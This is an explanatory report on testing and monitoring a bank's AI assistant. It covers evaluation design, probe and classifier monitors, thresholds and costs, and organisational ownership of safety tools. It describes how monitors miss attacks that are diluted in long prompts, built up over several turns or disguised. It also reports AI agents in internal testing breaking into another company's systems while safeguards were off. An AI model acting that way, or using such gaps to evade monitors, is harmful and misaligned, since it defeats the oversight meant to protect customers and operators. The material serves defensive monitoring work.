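Both rules block nearly all versions that fail 1% of the time. The rule with 300 tests would also block about a quarter of versions that fail only 0.1% of the time, and engineers would soon learn to rerun the test in the hope of passing. Doubling the number of tests mostly solves that problem. As with any such standard, the bank should choose its rule before it has results.

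The bank should rerun the evaluation whenever it introduces a new model, prompt or connected tool. Staff should compare the old and new versions reply by reply, because if each fails six tests but the tests are different, the new version has introduced six new faults. People should also read some of the new replies without the grader, since a new model may make mistakes that the criteria don't cover. The grader is usually a language model as well, and its supplier may update it. If the failure rate falls in the same week that the grader changes, the bank should regrade the old replies with the new grader before concluding that the application has improved.

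### A common core and local tests

Local tests also have drawbacks. A team that writes its own tests can make them easy without meaning to, because it tests for problems it has already thought of and probably fixed. The tests also take staff time to write and maintain, and nobody can compare their results with another product's.

Comparable results matter most to people who oversee many products, such as a risk committee deciding where to send its few specialists, and much less to an engineer fixing a single product. Shared tests also let a central team notice when a supplier's new model has made several products worse at once, which no single product team could see.

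The practical answer is to combine shared tests with product-specific ones. Every product in the banking group would take a common core of tests for harms that any chatbot can cause, such as encouraging self-harm or revealing personal information. The central team would fix the prompts, the grader and the scoring so that results are comparable across products. Each product team would add tests for harms specific to its product. To keep these tests from being too easy, the central team could review each team's list of harms and write some of the tests itself, without showing them to the developers.

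The two results should stay separate. Suppose the assistant fails 40 of the 2,000 shared prompts and 30 of the 300 local ones. The combined pass rate would be about 97%, hiding a 10% failure rate on the questions customers ask. If the risk committee wants a single page, that page can list each score on its own line, with the number of tests beside it.

The core should also change as teams learn. When several product teams have written nearly the same local test, the central team can move it into the core. The central team should then run the old and new cores side by side for at least one release, so that people can tell whether a lower score comes from a harder test or a worse product.

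## Running a shared monitor on one product's traffic

People choose the cases in an evaluation, but a monitor has to deal with whatever customers type. When Google DeepMind developed probes to detect cyberattack requests in prompts to Gemini, some that did well on short prompts missed nearly every attack in very long ones. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues reported the error rates and costs of several ways to fix this.

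### Why probes missed attacks in long prompts

Google's probes read the activations from one layer in the middle of the model, and the simplest averages its scores for all the tokens. Suppose that each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 10, that every other token scores −1, and that the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0. If the prompt contains 50 other tokens, the average is 6.3. If the same request comes with 900,000 tokens of program code, the average is

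(100 × 10 − 900,000 × 1) / 900,100 ≈ −1

which is about what the code would score by itself. Google's long test prompts were roughly that length. The averaging probe missed 14% of the attack requests in short prompts and 99% of those in long ones.

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it still missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts. Even if it gave each token in the request 100 times the weight of an ordinary token, the whole request would get only about 1% of the total weight.

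Training the attention probe on long prompts solved most of the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. A central team would face this cost more than once, since a probe trained on one model's activations generally has to be retrained for the next.

The researchers therefore looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. One design, MultiMax, uses only the highest-scoring tokens, so extra text can't dilute the score. But a long prompt contains many more harmless tokens that might score high by accident, and one version of MultiMax flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The design they selected for further tests calculates a weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. This reduces the effect of a single stray token, while a short harmful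 passage still stands out.

| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax, one version | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several conversation turns, and people who disguise their requests can get past every classifier in the study. The differences in performance among the top few designs were too small to show which was best.

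Kramár and colleagues tested whether the probes carried over from one product to another. The ordinary prompts used for training came from one Google product and those used for testing came from another, so the selected probe's false-positive rate of 0.7% on short prompts already reflects some change of setting. The two products' users are probably more like each other than like a bank's customers. Before reusing a probe, a central team should at least check how long a product's conversations run and how many turns they take.

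Kramár and colleagues do not report how many prompts Gemini's live probes flag or how many of those flags are wrong.

### Passing uncertain prompts to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also gave the probe two thresholds, so it does not have to decide every case. The system treats a prompt as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. If the score is in between, a language model reads the prompt and decides.

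With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second reader, this combination had a lower weighted error rate than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Flash read fewer than 10% of the prompts, though the reported share is 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The saving is far too large to be due to chance, but the gain in accuracy may be, because the margins of error overlap.

Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, because Flash also makes mistakes. It wrongly flagged 14% of the short cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks, about twice the selected probe's rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger and more expensive model, was a worse second reader than Flash at every level of spending. A central team should therefore measure the second reader's errors instead of assuming the bigger model is right.

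### What deployed classifiers cost

Anthropic has published more about live traffic. Its classifiers are meant to stop Claude, its AI assistant, from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early version, in which one language model checked prompts and another checked replies. This version added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the share that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. When Anthropic announced the system, it said the increase was not statistically significant.

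Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the cost in two steps. They first had a small language model screen every exchange and pass about 10% to a model roughly three times as expensive. The small model then accounted for most of the bill, because it read everything:

1 / (1 + 10% × 3) ≈ 77%

They next replaced the small model with a probe. They tested this version on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025 to January 2026 in a shadow deployment, in which a system makes decisions but does not act on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a language model, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

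| System | Computing cost (early version = 100) | Requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate checks of prompt and reply | 100 | 0.073% |
| One language model reading both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is convincing. If the early version added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, the newest would add about 0.8%, which is consistent with the figure of about 1% in Anthropic's post announcing the new system, *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

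The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but in their own comparison the early type of system refused only 0.073% of requests, and two of the other systems refused less than the final one. Some of the refused requests were presumably real attempts to get dangerous help, so the share of harmless requests refused should be below 0.05%. The company measured its own product, and the figures depend on where it set its thresholds.

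Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language models did. A company using such a system in a chemistry course should therefore expect a higher rate of wrong refusals than the average.

### A second check at the bank

Suppose that repairs have halved the number of real problems at the bank, to 50 in 50,000 conversations a day. The central team offers a new monitor with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, and the reviewers can still read 100 conversations a day. The monitor would produce

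real problems flagged = 90% × 50 = 45

false alarms = 2% × 49,950 = 999

precision = 45 / 1,044 ≈ 4%

Reviewers who picked 100 of these alerts at random would find about four real problems, so the action rate could not exceed about 4%.

Now suppose that a language model reads the 1,044 flagged conversations and passes on 90% of the real problems and 5% of the false alarms. About 40 real problems and 50 false alarms remain. The reviewers can read them all, and nearly half will be worth their time. In exchange, the second check throws away four or five real problems a day, and total recall falls:

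90% × 90% = 81%

The language model has to read only about 2% of the bank's conversations. Even if reading a conversation cost as much as producing it, the check would add about 2% to the cost of running the assistant.

The calculation works only if the second check can catch the first one's mistakes. If both flag an angry customer as a serious problem, most of the false alarms will get through. A probe and a language model may be a good pair for this. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a language-model classifier differed more than those of two language-model classifiers. They also found that combining the probe with a language model stopped more attacks than combining two language models.

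The figures of 90% and 2% are realistic for some problems and very optimistic for others. Google's selected probe caught 91% of attack requests in short prompts while flagging 0.7% of ordinary ones. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports much worse results for probes that look for errors in a model's instructions to other software. At the bank, such an error might be a payment to the wrong account. With the threshold set to catch 90% of errors, the probes also flagged about 34% of correct instructions in models with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 50% to 60% in models with about 8 billion.

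At 34%, the bank would get about 17,000 false alarms a day. A second check that removed 95% of them would leave about 850, still far more than the reviewers could read. For payments, the bank would do better to have ordinary software compare the account number with the one the customer gave.

### What each threshold costs

The central team can adjust the first check's threshold. The table shows three invented settings, each followed by the same second check. As before, having someone read a flagged conversation costs $2.

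| First check's threshold | Read by the language model | Real problems passed to reviewers | False alarms passed to reviewers | Problems missed | Daily cost of reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High (60% recall, 0.2% false positives) | 130 | 27 | 5 | 23 | $64 |
| Middle (90% recall, 2% false positives) | 1,044 | 40 | 50 | 10 | $180 |
| Low (98% recall, 10% false positives) | 5,044 | 44 | 250 | 6 | $588 |

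Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 13 more problems a day for an extra $116, or about $9 each. This is worthwhile even if they are all misquoted fees, which cost the bank $20 each. Lowering it from middle to low finds only about four more a day, at over $100 each, and needs nearly three times as many reviewers as the bank has. The bank would pay that to catch the exposure of a customer's details, which costs it $5,000, but not to catch a misquoted fee. If the monitor scores the two kinds of problem separately, the bank should set a separate threshold for each.

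Google faced the same choice between fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues repeated their selection of probes and thresholds, giving missed attacks a fifth of their usual weight. The selected design's false-positive rate on ordinary short prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, which would mean about 100 false alarms instead of 350 on 50,000 such conversations a day. Its false-positive rate on harmless cybersecurity questions fell from 6.7% to 2.0%. But the share of attacks it missed rose from 9% to 17% in short prompts and from 3% to 10% in long prompts.

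A threshold that works on one set of cases may not work on the next. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes monitors for AI agents with thresholds meant to keep the false-positive rate below 10%. On one set of tests, the rate was 18.7%. Another set had only 23 harmless cases, too few for the researchers to choose a threshold. Even if none of the 23 had set off the monitor, its false-positive rate could still have been as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence.

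The bank can estimate the monitor's false-positive rate without labeling any conversations. It can run the monitor for a day without sending anyone the alerts and count the flags. All but about 50 of the 50,000 conversations are harmless, so the share flagged will be very close to the false-positive rate. The bank should do this before it promises the reviewers a particular workload, and it still needs to check recall separately.

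### Delays and blocked customers

A probe adds very little delay. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, copying one model's activations added no measurable time to a single request, and 0.067% when the model handled eight requests at once. These figures exclude the time to run the probe itself, which should also be short. A language model takes longer, but with the middle threshold about 98% of customers would never have to wait for one.

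For the other 2%, the bank has to decide whether the assistant can act before the second check finishes. It can let the assistant quote a fee and correct any mistake later, but it should hold a payment until the check is done. Anthropic's system scores a reply as Claude writes it and can stop it partway. This keeps most of a dangerous answer from getting out, but at a bank it might leave a customer with half an instruction.

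The 50 false alarms that remain after both checks each day are only 0.1% of harmless conversations. Sending them to reviewers costs the bank $100 a day. If the monitor ends those conversations instead, it may cut off a customer who is trying to report a stolen card. An automatic block at the bank should therefore transfer the customer to a member of staff.

### Private logs and several languages

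A monitor usually has to read much more than its human reviewers should see. According to IT Brief UK, a technology news site, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reads whole conversations, but reviewers see only the interactions that appear problematic. The bank could adopt the same rule and hide account numbers and addresses from reviewers.

Hiding all personal details would make some alerts impossible to judge. If the assistant may have given a customer somebody else's address, a reviewer who sees the address blacked out cannot tell whose it was. Software could replace the address with a label such as "this customer's address" or "another customer's address". The bank also needs permission for a few people to read samples of unflagged conversations. It should settle this with its lawyers before it switches the monitor on, because it may not be able to recover logs it never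 kept.

A monitor's error rate can be much higher in one language than it is overall. Kramár and colleagues break down their results by prompt length and type but not by language. Suppose 2,500 of the bank's daily conversations are in Polish and the monitor wrongly flags 300 of them, or 12%. The overall false-positive rate could still be 2%, but Polish speakers would account for 5% of the conversations and 30% of the false alarms. If the monitor blocks the conversations it flags, Polish speakers would be much more likely than other customers to lose access to the assistant.

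The bank can find this out by counting flags separately for each language during the day's trial. Raising the threshold for Polish would reduce false alarms but might hide real problems, so someone who reads Polish has to check a sample. If the monitor cannot tell good Polish conversations from bad ones, the central team could translate all the Polish conversations before the monitor checks them, or send them straight to the language model.

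### Workloads that the monitor does not cover

A monitor protects only the workloads connected to it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's August technical report on the incident shows that the company already had safeguards that might have helped but was not using them in those tests.

OpenAI checks its customers' requests with systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity work. It switched them off for the tests so it could measure everything the models could do. OpenAI says the systems would have flagged the models' output as unsafe.

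The company also monitors its models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Before the incident, this monitoring had focused on employees' use of coding agents, with less attention to research workloads such as training and testing. In March 2026 OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was unmonitored, according to IT Brief UK. The figure covered only that traffic, so a manager could not have used it to judge monitoring across the whole company.

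OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model can act through software tools. It has already extended the monitoring to training and evaluations of its frontier models. It claims its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but detecting an incident is easier after studying it, and the claim does not establish how many false alarms the system would raise on an ordinary day.

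Better coverage would not have been enough without a better response. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment. Staff traced it to one of the cybersecurity tests, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

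OpenAI now expects staff who are paged about an alert to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The company is also working on a way to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers.

The bank could not apply that rule to every alert. Its first check alone would produce one every 83 seconds, and the 90 left after the second check would still arrive 16 minutes apart on average. It could apply the rule only to alerts about exposed customer details and unauthorised payments, and name a person on each shift who will receive those alerts and can switch off the function involved.

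The bank should also measure its coverage. Suppose that a fifth of its conversations take place in a phone app that nobody has connected to the monitor. If problems are equally common there,

share of all problems caught = coverage × recall = 80% × 81% ≈ 65%

The central team would still report a recall of 81%, because it tests the monitor only on connected traffic. Recall across all traffic may be lower than 65%, since the unconnected workloads probably include trials and new products, where more goes wrong.

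The central team can find missing workloads by comparing the list of connected ones with the bills for AI models, since any workload that calls an outside supplier's model should appear on a bill. The team can then send a made-up conversation with an obvious fault through each workload once a week. If the person on duty does not receive an alert, either the workload is no longer connected to the monitor or the alerts are going to someone who has left.

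## Who owns the tool, pays for it and acts on its results

At one company, an AI ethics team built a fairness measure into the platform that engineers used to test new versions of a product on live users. Few places would suit it better, since engineers already used the platform whenever they had to choose between versions. But *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) quotes a member of the team as saying that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

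A safety tool can measure the right thing and report it at the right time but still change nothing. This happens when nobody has time to deal with the results, when nobody is required to, or when the person who wants to act on them cannot delay a launch.

### Time, duty and authority

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in 19 organisations. Fourteen of them did this work alone, and 11 did it on top of their official jobs. The interviews took place in late 2019, and companies have created many more specialist posts since then, but the work still tends to come low on the list. More than 120 of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' 2026 review report this, including some of the latest. Companies put scarce engineers on the main model first, and start-ups have the least to spare for anything else. (The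 review covers Rakova and colleagues' study, so the two are not separate pieces of evidence.)

Product managers usually control a project's time and money. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them ethics specialists at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. When a company had not budgeted for work such as relabelling a faulty dataset, specialists sometimes tried to persuade the product team to pay for it. Product managers tended to resist recommendations that threatened the launch date.

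It is often unclear who has a duty to act. One of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said that raising a new concern led to the question "Whose job is this?" Some product teams in Ali and colleagues' study tried to hand everything to the ethics specialists, although only the product team understood its model well enough to do the work. Engineers who heard about fairness toolkits asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. If a central team supplies a measure without settling what result is acceptable, or who decides, engineers have no reason to act on the result.

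Specialists also lack authority. An applied scientist who joined a major launch to reduce its risks told Ahlawat and colleagues what the instructions had been: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." This company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Across 26 interviews at eight companies in 2023, the researchers found that specialists had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that nobody carried out. (That is 80% of the auditors, not of the recommendations, and most people who give advice for a living could probably say the same.)

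People who object without formal authority take a personal risk. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch. He saw no protection for anyone who did so, and said people in this position were often too junior for such decisions.

Specialists who cannot give orders have to persuade, and some have found inventive ways to do it. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. One data scientist's company had repeatedly rejected a fairness checklist. A colleague then suggested adding its questions to the privacy assessment, which every product team already had to complete before launch. This worked, and people from other teams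 began offering to help. A product manager scored models from 1 to 10 and gave low scores to those that came without a fairness analysis, because "Engineers, they just don't like low scores".

The practitioners knew the drawbacks of these tactics. The data scientist doubted that fairness work could depend on the privacy team for long, and two product managers thought that a number left out much of what mattered. Explaining fairness to colleagues also went largely unrewarded. One engineer wrote an introductory course in her spare time, and the company later gave it to all new employees. But managers tended to overlook such work, and it didn't count in most annual appraisals.

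Nearly all of this evidence comes from the specialists. Only four of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. One was a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team and said that problems "rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticised that company for racial bias in its algorithms, so his account is weak support for the product side. Still, product managers might reasonably reply that some recommendations were wrong or not worth the delay, and many of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees admitted that they knew little about how product teams reached their decisions. The interviews are therefore good evidence that recommendations often lead to no change, but weaker evidence about the reasons.

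### Four ways to divide the work

A company can make a tool optional, require it before release, place specialists in product teams, or share the upkeep with someone in each team. Many companies combine these. None of the interview studies compared the arrangements directly, so the table is based partly on inference.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who may change thresholds | Who answers alerts | How failure shows |
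|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-service | Central team for the tool; deploying team for the time to use it | Deploying team | Whoever switched the tool on | Nobody uses it, or nobody acts on it |
| Mandatory release check | Central team for the review; deploying team for paperwork and repairs | Central team | Deploying team before launch; often nobody afterwards | Box-ticking |
| Central specialists in product teams | Central team, or both by agreement | Specialist and product manager together | Specialist | Overload |
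| Shared ownership with local maintainers | Central team for the core; deploying team for the maintainer's time | Central team for the core; maintainer for local checks | Deploying team | Versions drift apart |

In *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 practitioners at ten organisations and found that both top-down and bottom-up structures created burdens for staff.

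Self-service takes the least negotiation and is a sensible way to try out a new tool, but the teams that sign up tend not to be the ones that most need it. The product teams willing to work with Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees often had a personal interest in ethics and some time to spare. Ali and colleagues' interviewees likewise worked closely with willing teams and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones. A central team can therefore get good reports from its users while learning nothing about the products most likely to do harm.

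A mandatory check reaches even indifferent teams. Some companies in Ahlawat and colleagues' study began with an optional review, and specialists had to go around asking teams to take part. The companies made the review mandatory once it was working well and leaders supported it. Product teams came to expect it and thought about possible harms beforehand. Senior leaders read the review documents closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked.

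Making the check mandatory can also lead teams to fill in paperwork without thinking, a worry that practitioners raised in several of the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed. A central team can look for this by counting how often the check leads to a change. If 200 releases in a row pass without a repair, either the products are excellent or the check is too easy, and the team can find out which by submitting a few versions with planted faults. Even with a release check, nobody owns live alerts unless the company appoints an owner separately.

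A specialist who sits with a product team can learn how the product works and help repair it, but the terms need to be clear in advance. The applied scientist in Ahlawat and colleagues' study said recent placements had all differed in when they began, how much the specialists could see and what priority they had. Some product teams did not provide a way to test the version customers would use, so the specialists had to write their own scripts to collect its output.

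There are also never enough specialists. If the banking group has three for its 12 product teams and each placement lasts two months, a full rotation will take eight months, and each team will have no specialist for six of them, while the alerts keep coming. The specialists will probably keep getting calls from teams they have left. Deng and colleagues report that many studies attribute burnout in this work to understaffing.

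With shared ownership, the central team maintains a common core and each product team names someone to maintain its local checks. The evidence is weakest for this arrangement, and none of it shows that local maintainers will keep an AI monitor in good order for years. Engineers outside Google's central team wrote most of the analysers in its code-checking system. Ahlawat and colleagues mention earlier research on privacy and security "champions", who tried out new practices with their own teams. Some of their interviewees had agreed joint performance targets with product teams, which should give both sides a reason to continue the work.

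The danger is that the copies slowly diverge. Suppose the central team issues four updates a year and each product team has an 80% chance of installing any one of them. The chance that a team has all four at the end of the year is

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

so only about five of the 12 teams would be up to date, and the central team could no longer compare their results. Reorganisations make this worse. An intern whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had three bosses in three months, and some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees found models that nobody fully understood because the original developers had left. The central team can prevent much of the drift by running the core itself as a service that every product uses. One company in Ahlawat and colleagues' study did this with its measurements. The local maintainer then has only local tests and settings to look after.

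### Who should control the settings

People disagree most about how much a deploying team should be allowed to change a tool. Some argue that the deploying team should adapt the tool because they know the product and have to act on the results. Others argue that a team with a launch date will adjust the tool until the inconvenient findings disappear, so the central team has to keep control.

Product teams know things that specialists don't. Some product teams in Ahlawat and colleagues' study resented outsiders telling them what was right for their platform, and many of the specialists partly agreed. These specialists saw their job as supplying good information and thought product managers should make the final decision, since a product also has to be useful and affordable. The applied scientist took this view despite being frustrated by how often teams compromised on ethics to move faster.

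Product teams may know their product well without knowing how to prevent harm. When they dealt with ethical problems without consulting the specialists, they sometimes duplicated existing work or missed the underlying cause, and the specialists had to do the job again. Product teams also face pressure to launch. Several interviewees who worked on generative AI said their companies had known before release about faults that later dominated the news. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get the work done if there was no legal risk and fairness would clearly hurt the product's results.

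These accounts show product teams setting findings aside, but not loosening a tool so that it stops producing them. None of the interview studies measured whether thresholds moved as a deadline approached. The bank's monitor shows why a team might loosen a tool. Moving it from the middle threshold to the high one, which flags fewer conversations, cuts the cost of reviewers from $180 to $64 a day but raises the number of missed problems from 10 to 23.

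Suppose the assistant's product manager pays the reviewers, while the bank compensates customers from a general fund. Moving from the middle threshold to the high one saves the manager $116 a day. The monitor misses 13 more problems a day, but they cost the manager nothing. An honest manager could make this change, because the reviewers will have fewer false alarms to read and will probably say that the tool has improved.

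The central team is tempted in the opposite direction, toward the low threshold, because it wants to report high recall and does not pay for the reviewing. Its independence protects it from launch pressure but gives it no reason to care about other teams' workload. With the low threshold, the deploying team would have to find another $408 a day for reviewers, which is poor value if most of the problems are misquoted fees.

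One remedy is to charge the compensation to the product manager as well. If all 13 extra missed problems are misquoted fees, at $20 each, the high threshold saves $116 and costs 13 × $20 = $260, so the manager will leave the threshold alone. The low threshold still isn't worth its cost, and the manager's interest now matches the bank's. But the bank pays compensation only for mistakes that come to light. If customers notice and report fewer than

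$116 / $260 ≈ 45%

of them, raising the threshold saves the manager money again. Many people never check a fee. The bank therefore also needs someone outside the product team to look for missed problems and to approve any change that would increase them.

A separate place on the organisation chart does not make that person independent. Companies laid off several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, before or after the interviews, and one interviewee said executives could wipe out such teams' work overnight. Specialists also chose projects partly to win support, and narrowed their requests when they expected a product team to object. A central team that relies on product managers for its budget, or for permission to look at a product, will learn to avoid awkward questions.

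### Fixed minimum checks and local additions

The bank's evaluation already combines a common core of tests with local ones, and a similar division can settle much of this dispute. The central team requires a short list of minimum checks, and product teams may add their own. A product team can also choose to flag more conversations, but it needs approval from outside the product line to flag fewer or to weaken the minimum checks.

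Some minimum checks will be wrong for some products. For example, a check against showing one customer another's details may fail a mortgage assistant that correctly shows a joint loan to both borrowers. The product team should be able to get an exception, as long as the company records who asked for it, why, who approved it and when it ends. Thirty days is a reasonable limit, after which the check applies again unless someone renews the exception. The end date matters because, as Ahlawat and colleagues found, product teams repeatedly postpone work that is not among their own goals. Some of the companies they studied already separated repairs that had to happen before a release from those that could wait for a later one.

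The log of exceptions can help locate problems. If 20 of the 24 exceptions in a quarter concern the same check, the check is probably faulty and the central team should repair it. If 15 of the 24 come from one product team, someone should find out why.

Disputes should be settled by someone with no stake in the launch. Lawyers often do this. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that if a single lawyer declared something a legal requirement, executives could not stop it, however much they disagreed. Relying on lawyers works well for harms that a law covers but badly for other harms. An interviewee whose team had moved from explaining AI systems to legal compliance said that the team now did the right thing for the company but not for the people using its products. A bank would do better to have its chief risk officer settle disputes, with advice from its lawyers.

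Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several of the 13 groups recommended a stronger power, a veto on AI systems that no other consideration could overrule. People at many levels, from individual employees to board members, could use it. The participants had chosen to attend because they cared about responsible AI, and they did not have to face the consequences of their recommendations. If hundreds of people held such a veto, one mistaken employee could permanently stop a harmless product. It makes more sense to reserve the veto for a few severe harms and let any employee ask the chief risk officer to use it.

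Companies could give these decisions to a review board instead, but Deng and colleagues found that such boards are fairly rare and often lack clear authority or resources. If a board can only give advice, the dispute returns to the product manager after an extra step.

Fixed checks also take some of the pressure off individuals. If a failed check holds the release automatically, the product manager has to ask for an exception, so a junior specialist doesn't have to ask for a delay in launch week.

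### An ownership table for the bank

The table assigns the work on the bank's customer-service assistant. "Group" means the banking group's risk budget, which product managers cannot cut, and "product" means the assistant's own budget.

| Job | Owner | Budget | If the owner is away, late or in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and update the monitor and the shared tests | Head of the central team | Group | Chief risk officer |
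| Choose the minimum checks | Chief risk officer | Group | Board's risk committee |
| Write and maintain local tests | A named engineer on the assistant's team, one day a week | Product | A named deputy |
| Flag more conversations | Product manager, up to what reviewers can read | Product | Head of the central team |
| Flag fewer conversations | Head of the central team, at the product manager's request | Group | Chief risk officer |
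| Read ordinary flags by the next working day | Supervisor of the reviewers | Product | Product manager |
| Respond within 30 minutes to alerts about exposed details or unauthorised payments | Duty manager, who can switch off the function | Product | Security officer on call |
| Repair confirmed faults by an agreed date | Assistant's lead engineer | Product | Product manager, then chief risk officer |
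| Compensate customers | Product manager | Product | Chief risk officer |
| Approve exceptions, for up to 30 days | Chief risk officer | Group | The release waits |
| Search for missed problems each month | An analyst on the central team | Group | Head of the central team |
| Confirm each month that every name is current | Central team's coordinator | Group | Head of the central team |

Each job has one owner, because when two people share an alert, each can assume the other has dealt with it. The real table should give names and telephone numbers as well as job titles. If an exception request goes unanswered, the release waits, which gives the product manager a reason to chase the decision. If the release went ahead instead, exceptions could be approved because the risk officer was too busy to review them.

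The engineer's day a week adds up to 2.4 full-time engineers across 12 products. Unless the bank reduces the engineers' other work to make room, they will maintain the tests in the evenings for a while and then stop. The work should also count in their appraisals. According to Deng and colleagues, some companies have made documentation for evaluating models part of people's performance targets, which has helped to keep a tedious job going.

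Reorganisations will eventually make the table out of date, so a manager who moves someone listed in it should have to name a successor before the move takes effect. The central team should also rehearse the urgent jobs. When one of its weekly test conversations sets off a severe alert, it can sometimes ask the duty manager to switch off payments in a test copy of the assistant. The rehearsal may reveal that someone with the formal authority to do this doesn't have the password.

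## Specifying, testing and buying a safety tool

A bank can name an owner for every job and still adopt a monitor that misses most of the problems in its conversations. Someone has to find this out before the reviewers start to rely on it. The deploying team should write down what the tool must do, test it on local data against a pass mark chosen beforehand, and agree on support, changes and how to stop using it. These steps apply whether the monitor comes from a supplier or free from the bank's own central team, because it can fail in the same ways. The bank's purchasing staff will probably insist on written requirements and a contract for a supplier's tool, but the team may be tempted to switch on a free internal one without them.

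### A hospital alert that missed most cases

The best-documented warning comes from hospitals that used the Epic Sepsis Model to monitor patients. The model is a clinical tool, not an AI safety tool, but hospitals got it ready-made from a supplier and ran it on live data. Busy staff had to respond to its alerts, much as the bank's reviewers do.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes software for medical records, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold that the hospital chooses.

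In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen stay with sepsis than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, while Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

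Michigan's threshold was within the range that Epic suggested. According to a summary by the NHLBI, a US government research institute, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it sent alerts for 18% of all stays. Of the roughly 6,900 stays with an alert, only 843 involved sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false alarms. The model also added little to the doctors' own judgement. Only 7% of the cases were ones that the model caught and a clinician had missed.

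Epic's figures may have been honest. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. A hospital could have found both problems by asking Epic how it defined a case and then testing the model on a few months of the hospital's own records.

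In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same visits. This time the results were broadly in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The new version is clearly better, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

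Even so, the four health systems could not have shared a setting. To compare them, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of cases in each place:

| Health system | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged visits that involved sepsis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Michigan | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 35 | 20% |

Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, while Michigan's threshold of 14 would have given Emory's staff many more alerts.

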